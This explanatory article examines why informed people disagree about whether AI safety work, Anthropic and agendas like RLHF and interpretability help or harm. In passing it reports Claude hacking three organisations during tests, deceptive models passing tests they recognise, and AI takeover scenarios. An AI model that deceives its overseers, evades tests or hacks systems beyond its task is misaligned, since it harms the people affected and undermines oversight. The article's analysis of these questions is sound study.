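# Peer disagreement over whether AI safety work helps or harms

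## What does it mean to say that AI safety work is net positive or net negative?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by escaping its developers' control or by giving a few people far too much power. Much of it is technical research. For example, some researchers deliberately train a model to deceive so that they can practise catching deception. Others build filters against users who try to trick a model into giving dangerous help, or protect the training process from anyone who might plant a secret loyalty in the model. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, lists 39 practical projects of this kind. Other people work on regulation and company policy.

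Much AI safety research happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic is the usual example of a safety-focused lab, meaning a company that builds frontier AI and gives safety as a main reason for doing so. Universities, nonprofits and individuals living on small grants also do safety research. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, supports many of them. It has paid $200,000 towards a research group at Cambridge and $316,000 for an eight-week programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, according to Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers.

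People who know AI safety work well, and have mostly read the same papers, disagree about whether it does more good than harm. Some critics think that safety research makes AI systems more powerful or brings them sooner (a capability externality), or that it reassures people who ought to be worried. Supporters think that dangerous systems will be built anyway and that someone needs to learn to control them.

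AI safety work is net positive if it makes the world better overall than it would have been otherwise, and net negative if it makes the world worse. The sign of an effect is whether it is good or bad overall, regardless of its size. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, so a researcher with a credence of 0.6 that her project is net positive thinks it is somewhat more likely to help than harm. Size also matters, because a project with a 60% chance of doing a little good and a 40% chance of doing enormous harm is a bad bet.

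### Two diners and a bill

Philosophers have only recently taken up the old everyday question of how to respond when a well-informed colleague disagrees. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Tonight neither is tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the one who got $43 should be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

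The two diners are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed and equally likely to be right. Peers need not match in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists ability, background knowledge, time spent, bias and several other factors that affect a person's chance of being right, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

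The friend's answer of $45 tells the first diner nothing new about the prices on the bill, only that one of two people equally good at arithmetic has made a mistake. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence rather than about the question itself. Christensen gives another example, in which a professor reads that professors vastly overrate their own teaching. She has learnt nothing about her own lectures in particular, but she now has a reason to be less sure that they are good.

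Christensen defends the conciliatory view, on which one must move one's credence towards a peer's when the two disagree. The steadfast view allows one to sometimes keep one's credence despite the disagreement. Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes as an opponent, holds that a conflict between a stranger's opinion and one's own can itself defeat the stranger's credibility, because from one's own perspective the stranger is mistaken.

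Both views apply to any difference in credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts any such difference as a disagreement, though it grants that this usage is slightly artificial. Two researchers whose credences that the work helps are 0.6 and 0.51 disagree in this sense, although both think it more likely helps than hurts. But the diners have an important advantage over the researchers because they know that they are answering the same question.

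### Unit, baseline and time span

The claim that AI safety work is net negative becomes definite only when the speaker specifies which work she is judging, what she is comparing it with, and how far into the future she is counting its effects. People seldom specify these things, and many apparent contradictions disappear when they do.

People can judge a person, a project, a lab, an agenda or the whole field to be net positive or net negative. An agenda is a line of safety research with a shared method, such as interpretability, in which researchers look inside a trained network to work out how it reaches its answers. A researcher's work on detecting deception can be good for the world even if the company that employs her is bad for it, since the company does many other things, including building more powerful models. A project can likewise be good for the world even if the person behind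 it is not. Karnofsky says that he has heard many stories of people who did great safety work and also badly annoyed somebody, and he half-seriously imagines the annoyance outweighing the work.

Adding up verdicts on the parts of a safety effort does not always give the right verdict on the whole. Karnofsky asks his listeners to imagine ten AI companies with similarly capable models, three of which have made their models impossible to steal. A government that wants to steal a model will take one from the other seven, so the protection has almost no safety benefit until all ten companies have it. One person could therefore call a single company's anti-theft programme a waste of money while another calls the industry-wide effort very valuable, without either being mistaken.

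The baseline for judging safety work is what would have happened without it. A person can consistently believe that the world is safer with a particular lab than it would be if the lab closed tomorrow, and also that the world would be safer if nobody had founded it. Both beliefs can hold, for example, if she thinks that founding the lab set off a race among its rivals and that closing it now would not stop them.

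Karnofsky thinks people who worry about AI should be willing to work at AI labs. This view depends on his baseline, a world where everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies. He expects that progress in that world would slow slightly while less worried people took the investment and much of the talent, and he thinks this would be worse on the whole. He also says that ideally the world would move a lot slower. A critic who compares Anthropic with that slower world might find it harmful without disputing any of Karnofsky's predictions. For someone deciding whether to take a job, Karnofsky's baseline is the relevant one, because her refusal would not bring about the slower world. It is much less clear that this baseline settles whether Anthropic as a whole deserves praise.

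The choice of baseline also complicates judgments about individual grants. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (2023) highlight some of the Long-Term Future Fund's best grants, but add that any given one would quite probably have been funded from elsewhere. So even if a training programme did a lot of good, the grant that paid for it may have made hardly any difference.

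Time span matters in much the same way. Karnofsky gives the example of a charity that hands out bed nets. The nets prevent malaria, and few people doubt that this is good. But if the nets are judged by their effects on every future generation, he says, the result is "a complete mess," and the odds that the overall effect is good are very close to 50/50. It is consistent to believe that the nets did good and that nobody can tell whether they will have made history go better, and most people would probably accept both claims.

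### 60/40 against "50+ε%"

Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, interviewed Karnofsky on 25 and 28 July 2025, and 80,000 Hours released the recording on 30 October. Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. Neither man opposes AI safety. Their exchange is useful because they start with numbers that look different and then find out why.

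Wiblin asked whether someone working on a well-defined safety project could be reasonably confident that it was beneficial, say 60/40, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky said things had become somewhat clearer over the past ten years, "but not a tonne". He thought that most listeners who go into AI hope to improve the next several billion years, and that anyone confident of doing so is wrong.

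Karnofsky took alignment research as his test case because it "seems really nice." A researcher tries to detect whether an AI is scheming and to make it stop. This could still do harm if her method excites people and draws them away from another approach that would have worked, or if it works well enough to convince everyone that the problem is solved when it isn't. Wiblin added that a group of humans might use better control over AI to seize power. Karnofsky also suggested that the AIs might have been better than people, in which case the research would keep an intellectually unsophisticated species in charge of the universe permanently.

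Wiblin then said that 51/49 sounded realistic to him over a billion years. But if he imagined looking back in 20, 30 or 50 years on work such as interpretability, alignment and security, he felt that "we're maybe more at the 60/40 point now". Karnofsky replied that he would probably agree that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope narrows, but over the long run he thought even 51/49 was too generous. He said people always overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that the more considerations they discover, the closer the figure gets to "50+ε%", where ε is an arbitrarily small amount.

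These two numbers are credences in different claims, and one person can hold both. Suppose Wiblin is right that a project has a 0.6 chance of looking good after 50 years. Suppose also that the 50-year verdict is a weak guide to the final one, so a project that looks good by then has a 0.55 chance of being good over the whole future, and one that looks bad has a 0.45 chance. The long-run credence is then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51. If the 50-year verdict were a strong guide, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.55 and 0.45, the long-run credence would be 0.58. (The figures are invented for illustration.) So the difference in time span could explain the whole gap between the two men's numbers. How large the gap should be depends on how closely the next few decades are tied to everything after them, and people can genuinely disagree about that.

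"60/40" is also ambiguous in a second way, which neither of them mentions. In Wiblin's opening question, the 40 included neutral projects as well as harmful ones. A few minutes later he said that by far the most likely outcome for almost all of this work is that it makes no difference, and that if it does have an effect, it is more likely to help than to harm. If nine projects in ten change nothing and the rest divide 60/40, then 6% help and 4% harm. A colleague who said "that project almost certainly won't be net positive" would then be agreeing with Wiblin.

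The agreement on the nearer future is also tentative. Karnofsky said "probably", and he had just complained that AI has too many considerations pointing in opposite directions. Wiblin raised one that matters within decades. Having fewer AI projects, under tighter control, makes it easier to prevent an AI takeover but also easier for a small group of people to take power. Two people who weigh those dangers differently could disagree about whether a policy is net positive over 20 years, even if they used the same unit and baseline.

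They also differ a little over which number a person choosing a career should care about. Karnofsky chooses the long-run one, since that is what draws most people to AI, and he suggests that anyone who wants a smaller, more reliable benefit consider farm animal welfare or global poverty. He still calls AI safety a great cause and high impact, but says he has to live with the possibility that his ultimate effect will be negative.

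### A grantmaker's ceiling

On 29 August 2023, Linch (Linchuan Zhang), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, published an appeal for donations with a colleague. One reader replied that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 but for a worry that AI safety is really a front for funding the advancement of AI capabilities. Linch commented that he could not convince the reader that donating was definitely net positive, "because such a claim wouldn't be true". He did not think that any longtermist project, meaning one that aims to improve the far future, could have a high probability of being net positive for that future. He gave the threshold for "high" as ">70%? >60%?".

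He thought the ceiling was even lower for people who do not put most of their credence on human extinction being a near- or medium-term danger. This fits the calculation above. If AI might kill everyone within decades, lowering that risk matters for the whole future, so whether the work helps or harms in the near term is a strong guide to whether it does so in the long term. If extinction is unlikely, the near-term effect is a weak guide, and the probability moves back towards a half.

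Linch sets this ceiling because any particular plan depends on a long chain of steps. Someone who wants to persuade a senator to back a limit on the size of AI models has to be right about the senator, the bill and the effect of the limit, with little evidence to check any of those judgments. Linch compares each action to a flip of a slightly biased coin. The total effect of many actions should be positive more reliably than the effect of any one of them. If 101 independent projects of equal size each had a 55% chance of helping, more would help than hurt about 84% of the time. Karnofsky accepts similar reasoning for a doubling of all safety work at once.

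Linch doubts that real projects are this simple. One terrible grant could wipe out the gains from all the good ones. The projects also share assumptions, so if their funders are wrong about something basic, most of the projects may speed up dangerous AI. He guessed that the correlation between projects was high, though not close to perfect.

Linch's 60 or 70% is a rough figure. Later in the same thread, he asked readers not to trust his exact probabilities and wrote that anything from barely above 50% to about 90% seemed defensible. The figure is also an upper limit, so it is compatible with Karnofsky's 50+ε. The two would disagree about the long run only if Linch thought typical projects came near that limit.

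Linch and the reluctant donor, by contrast, were both judging whether giving the next dollar to one fund was better than keeping it. Linch regarded the donor's worry as the most obvious way the fund could do harm, and he kept asking for donations. The donor found the worry at least partly true and kept the money. Defining their terms more precisely will not reconcile them, because they disagree about how likely the harm is.

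## Why do informed people split over safety-focused AI labs?

Most of the published argument about safety-focused labs concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and approach to safety, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

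A day earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which states that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the idea that led to Anthropic's founding, which is that a careful AI company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company.

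Amodei claims that Anthropic is net positive, and he states his baseline. The signatories name no baseline, so someone could sign and still think that the same world without Anthropic would be worse. They also want opposite things. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible. The eighty signatures therefore don't show that eighty people think Anthropic is net negative.

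### Why supporters want Anthropic in the race

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for about seven years and came to lead its team studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he judges the company net positive "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes.

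Carlsmith argues that companies at the frontier can do some valuable things that outsiders can't do, or can't do as well. They can study frightening behaviour in the most capable models and publish what they find, show other companies how to test for danger, tell lawmakers what the technology can do, and switch to automated safety research on a huge scale at the right moment. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and the good looks larger to him than the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, bringing powerful AI sooner and taking risks of its own. He also feels worse about today's AI industry when he pictures it without Anthropic.

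He qualifies all of this, noting that the comparison is fair only if one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He distrusts any story in which the company does the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He is also less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm.

Carlsmith also thinks that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. Greg Colbourn, a reader, commented that the post justified not working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite. But Anthropic could have a serious chance of causing a catastrophe and still lower the total risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 22% without Anthropic and 20% with it, and that Anthropic's own model does the damage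 in half of the catastrophes with it. Anthropic then has a 10% chance of ending the human future but has lowered the total risk by two percentage points. That reduction will not persuade someone who thinks no company may run a 10% risk of killing everybody, whatever its rivals do. Carlsmith himself thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, but he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own.

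Whether Anthropic lowers the risk or raises it depends largely on what its rivals would do without it. Karnofsky says in the 80,000 Hours interview that they would carry on much as before, because he thinks too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic dropped out, those people would be delighted and would find it easier to hire others who want to win. Many people who worry about AI instead see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like all of them to slow down but each speeds up for fear of falling behind. Karnofsky says that if this were true, racing would be like littering, and he would agree that it was wrong.

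Some philosophers hold that a person should act as she would want everyone who reasons like her to act. Karnofsky replies that his rivals do not reason like him, so his own restraint would not make theirs more likely. Carlsmith gives much the same reply in a footnote.

Wiblin objected that around 2019 to 2021 there were only two or three leading labs, run by people worried about AI, so restraint at one might have encouraged restraint at the others. Karnofsky thought this was partly right, but said the slowdown would still have been moderate and nobody was doing much with the extra time back then. Wiblin also suggested that today's leaders might be more frightened in private than in public. Karnofsky said he would be astonished, and embarrassed, if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

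He describes three ways in which a company at the frontier can reduce risk. It can invent safety measures and make them cheap enough that competitors adopt them. Anthropic did the first part with Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against dangerous requests. A company can also attract recruits by being responsible, so that competitors have to become more responsible to keep up. And it can tell the public how powerful models behave and how people use them, which helps even if no competitor changes.

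Amodei encourages a competition over responsibility that he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its good practices, he asks the candidate to say so to the companies they turned down. He says a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this approach, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

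It is also hard to tell whether a measure that spreads is a safety measure. Karnofsky grants that rivals have widely copied the techniques for training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He says some critics conclude from this popularity that the techniques were commercial improvements all along.

### Why critics think it does harm

Anthropic is one of the strongest competitors in the industry, and its success gives the others a reason to hurry. According to Mint, the company's filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, told investors to think twice, saying that Anthropic's leaders warn the public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction and then boast to investors that such AI is their competitive advantage.

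AI development seems to be speeding up. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

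Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and Anthropic's own safety standard, which he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works from second place, though less well, and Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic needs to be first.

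Critics also object that Anthropic absorbs people who would otherwise hold AI companies to account. Carlsmith calls this a real concern, because when so many safety researchers work for one company, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise it, and leave nonprofits and governments short of staff. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" by joining the company. He also admits that this concern is a reason to think Anthropic might be net negative, and that it could make his picture of the industry without Anthropic misleading.

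The worry about silence is partly about formal rules. Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. It has dropped them, and Carlsmith thinks they were bad. He needs approval only for public writing about his work at Anthropic, although he keeps the communications team informed about his other writing on AI. He says social pressure can restrict what people say even where the rules don't.

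A company with a reputation for caution may also lead lawmakers to think the problem is being handled. The Center for AI Safety goes further, accusing Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, replies in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. He says the company would revise the draft to leave more to the states. Mowshowitz did not think the draft came close to a very strong standard.

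Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic doesn't do this, and writes that Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him on television whether AI could kill all humans.

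The last complaint is about broken or weakened commitments. Some early investors came away believing that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it now does. Carlsmith thinks the company's early reluctance was genuine, because it held back to its own disadvantage. He distinguishes abandoning a sincere intention from breaking a promise, but says that if the company did break a promise, that would be a reason to expect it to break others.

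### Minus 75 per dollar

In a 2025 thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, someone asked for a score for each AI company based on its effect on the future per dollar spent. One commenter gave an average AI company −100 and Anthropic −75. The commenter thought that Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one controlled by anyone else. The same person saw a significant chance, though below half, that Anthropic is the worst company of all, because its concern for safety might create a false sense of security and block good regulation. Another commenter rated Anthropic as more damaging than OpenAI, arguing that it is the best at getting people who fear extinction to sell out and stay quiet. That commenter was uncertain by orders of magnitude but gave only negative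 numbers.

A score of −75 sounds like a verdict that the world would be better without Anthropic, but that depends on where Anthropic's money would otherwise go. Suppose each score counts only what a dollar does where it is spent. If every dollar would have gone to an average AI company, Anthropic's existence is worth 25 points per dollar. If every dollar would have stayed out of AI, it costs 75 points. The break-even point is where three quarters of the money would have gone to average AI companies anyway. Above that, the commenter's own numbers make Anthropic net positive. (The commenter may already have allowed for this, in which case −75 is the final answer.)

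In this sum, Karnofsky's expectation that less worried people would take the investment implies a share well above three quarters. A critic who thinks Anthropic attracted a good deal of new money and talent to AI would estimate a lower share.

Other people in these discussions hold mixed views. One thought Anthropic's record on commitments and policy was bad but its capabilities work was still net positive, because it is much more able and willing to do safety work than its rivals. Another called the capabilities work "probably somewhat net positive" but could imagine changing their mind. A former employee found it quite plausible that the company is net negative, as almost any important actor in a complicated situation might be, but would still bet on Anthropic to support better policies than any other lab.

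### Five questions

The two sides agree about a lot. Carlsmith supports a global, enforceable way to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Karnofsky says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development. They differ from the critics mostly in how they answer five questions.

Whether Anthropic does more good than harm can depend on how much it speeds up AI. In the calculation above, its net value is 15 points per dollar if 90% of its money would have gone to average labs anyway, and −25 if only 50% would have. The size of the speedup also changes over time. By Karnofsky's own account, withdrawing would have slowed AI down more ten years ago than it would now.

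The difficulty of making AI safe matters just as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic is great if its approaches can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than they can handle. In the easier case, a careful lab whose methods spread could remove most of the danger, while in the harder case those methods are not good enough and AI development is still faster. Views on difficulty don't fully determine which side people take, though. Carlsmith thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the best plan he knows of relies on luck or on getting AIs to solve the problem. He can still support Anthropic because he expects it to help with slowing down as well as with technical research.

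It matters whether Anthropic will accept large losses for the sake of safety. It can publish research and filter out dangerous requests without losing much. But Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race altogether, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. If Anthropic only ever takes measures that involve small losses, its supporters have to show that these are enough to make up for the extra competition.

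Anthropic's effect on lawmaking may outweigh everything else it does, since a law binds every lab. Karnofsky says the world cannot reach a low level of risk without government policy. Anthropic's greatest contribution could be evidence and support that help pass strong laws. But if its reputation and lobbying delay or weaken those laws, then by Karnofsky's own reasoning it is obstructing what matters most.

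The disagreement is also about values, in particular how bad it would be to lose the race. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and gives this as a reason not to stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) says he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he too would continue, as slowly as he could without losing. People who think a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as extinction will value a strong American lab even if it speeds up AI development, while those who think extinction is far worse will accept a greater risk of falling behind to gain time.

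### What happened in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle risk as its models improve. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that in the 2023 version the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. That promise could have forced it to pause while its competitors carried on, and the new version dropped the commitment to pause alone. The Center for AI Safety cites this change as proof that the company weakened its safety pledges.

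Karnofsky's account of the race suggests that if a lone pause mostly helps less careful rivals, Anthropic's promise to pause was a bad one and the company was right to withdraw it. Even so, outsiders lost a rule, set in advance, that let them know when Anthropic would stop and complain if it didn't. Amodei now says that if the company ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", which leaves the company to judge when that point has come. Carlsmith had already written that earlier, smaller changes to the policy showed the limits of relying on voluntary commitments. Anyone who supported Anthropic because of the promise should now think less of the company, though people who never believed the promise have less reason to change their minds.

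On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. It found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI, Meta and Google reported similar incidents between July and September. Anthropic exists to be more careful than other labs, so making much the same mistake counts against the idea that its practices are far ahead of theirs. But Anthropic also looked for the problem and published what it found, which is the third of Karnofsky's ways to reduce risk. Google disclosed its incident only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. How much the hacking should worry people depends on the difficulty question. If Amodei is right that careful choices can make the risks very small, better testing procedures will fix this. Otherwise the incidents are an early sign of what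 more capable models will do.

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed that they give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

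Supporters can point to OpenAI's halted release as evidence that responsible behaviour spreads. It also poses a difficulty for Karnofsky, because it suggests that more companies might slow down together than he thought. But it is weak evidence for either conclusion, since it is a single case and OpenAI had its own hacking incident to worry about. The critics had a stronger point on lawmaking. Anthropic was circulating its draft bill in the same month, and Cimino admitted that the ideas on pacing were so new that the company had not worked out how, or whether, to put them into law.

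On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

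Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction, but his model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. (He thinks the model underestimates this effect a little.) Both could be right, because Amodei is judging how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but it does very little to answer the complaint that the company speeds up AI.

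Lifland thought more highly of the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. So Anthropic could do more for safety by getting that law passed than by changing its own schedule.

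Some observers doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors about the delay in October, as a risk to its business. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not see it as a loss, but index funds had to buy shares at the close, so the rise is hard to interpret. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley replied to readers who saw only a delay that the company also gives something up by moving so many researchers from capabilities to safety.

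At least the doubt about dates can be settled. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and they could check when training starts. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

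## Why do informed people split over particular safety research agendas?

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both count safety research among the main benefits of having a careful company at the frontier. That benefit disappears if the research does more harm than good, and some informed people think that parts of it do. They usually worry about its capability externalities, the ways it could speed up AI. A method for making a model more honest might also make it more accurate. A model that no longer insults people will sell better, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful one. A discovery about how networks store facts could help an engineer build a cheaper network.

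People disagree about how large these side effects are and whether they are bad. The most detailed debate on both points is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where each side eventually gave a numerical estimate of the time lost.

### Training on people's ratings

A language model that has only learnt to predict internet text may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people have written or chosen as good.

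Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. About two months after ChatGPT launched, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (25 January 2023) against people who thought it had done more harm than good.

He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AIs, to judge a model's actions and train it towards the ones they like. He never expected plain RLHF to be enough, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a model might behave well only until it is strong enough to overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to took no interest in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would move on to fixing it. More ambitious methods, such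 as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, also build on it.

Critics of RLHF argue that it makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings in money and hastens dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF added little revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He also argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

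A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver replied in the comments that the details of this case did show otherwise. He said RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from two years earlier. He guessed that ChatGPT alone, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

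Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that most people hadn't noticed. They noticed when ChatGPT came out because it was easy to use, but he thought they would otherwise have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also complained that if every cause of AI investment got as much credit as Oliver was giving, the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. He later partly withdrew this, because independent effects don't simply add. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion.

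The two then estimated how much sooner the added investment would bring powerful AI. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to that. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building general AI than most AI investment does, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. He also worried that more companies would join in and that regulation would become harder to pass.

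Their disagreement about RLHF is wider than these ranges suggest. Half of Oliver's figure is four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, so RLHF accounts for little of his one to four weeks. In a footnote added much later, he "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That guess covers only his own contribution, so it isn't directly comparable to Oliver's estimate for the whole technique.

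Early in 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot became known as Sydney and behaved very badly. Oliver took up another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF. If so, he argued, a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. One reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in a way that older models trained without RLHF did not. Oliver was sceptical but thought this plausible, and he offered a bet. Sydney's behaviour couldn't settle the question, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how much of it came from the method and how much from bad data.

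Christiano's claim that RLHF was bound to happen also makes his own work look less beneficial. He accepts this up to a point, but says the work was valuable for getting started on the next problem sooner. However, he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about the size of one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He thinks the most compelling argument against his impact is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. If so, the work did less good than he had hoped, but it didn't necessarily do harm.

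Since then, critics have widened the complaint to all practical alignment work, arguing that customers, investors and governments will accept a well-behaved model much more readily than a badly behaved one. Christiano had already responded to this argument in his post. He compared keeping AI unhelpful in order to delay it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He also thought that holding back RLHF would make people underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt, undoing most of the benefit of the delay.

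AI companies have adopted RLHF so widely that nobody can now keep it from them. But Christiano wrote that research on it "should be justified by an argument that it actually helps address important failures", and he never claimed that all progress on RLHF was progress on safety.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers might, for example, locate the part of a trained network that seems to recognise false statements, switch it off, and check whether the model's answers change as they predicted. They hope to catch problems that don't show up in the model's behaviour. A deceptive model can give answers its developers rate highly, and can pass any test that it recognises as a test. Deception would be much harder if researchers could read the model's reasoning directly.

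The understanding gained from interpretability could also help someone who only wants a more powerful model. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on how networks recall something from much earlier in a document. An engineer at any company could read it, notice that the network does this wastefully, and design one that does it with half the computing power. The company could then use the savings to build a larger model, even if the research never made anything safer. Critics also worry that a company will show the public an impressive picture of one small part of a model and leave people thinking the company understands the rest.

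The usual reply is Christiano's presumption that accidental contributions are small, which is fairly strong here. Companies can improve a network without understanding it by trying hundreds of changes and keeping those that raise the scores, and they have many more people doing this than there are interpretability researchers.

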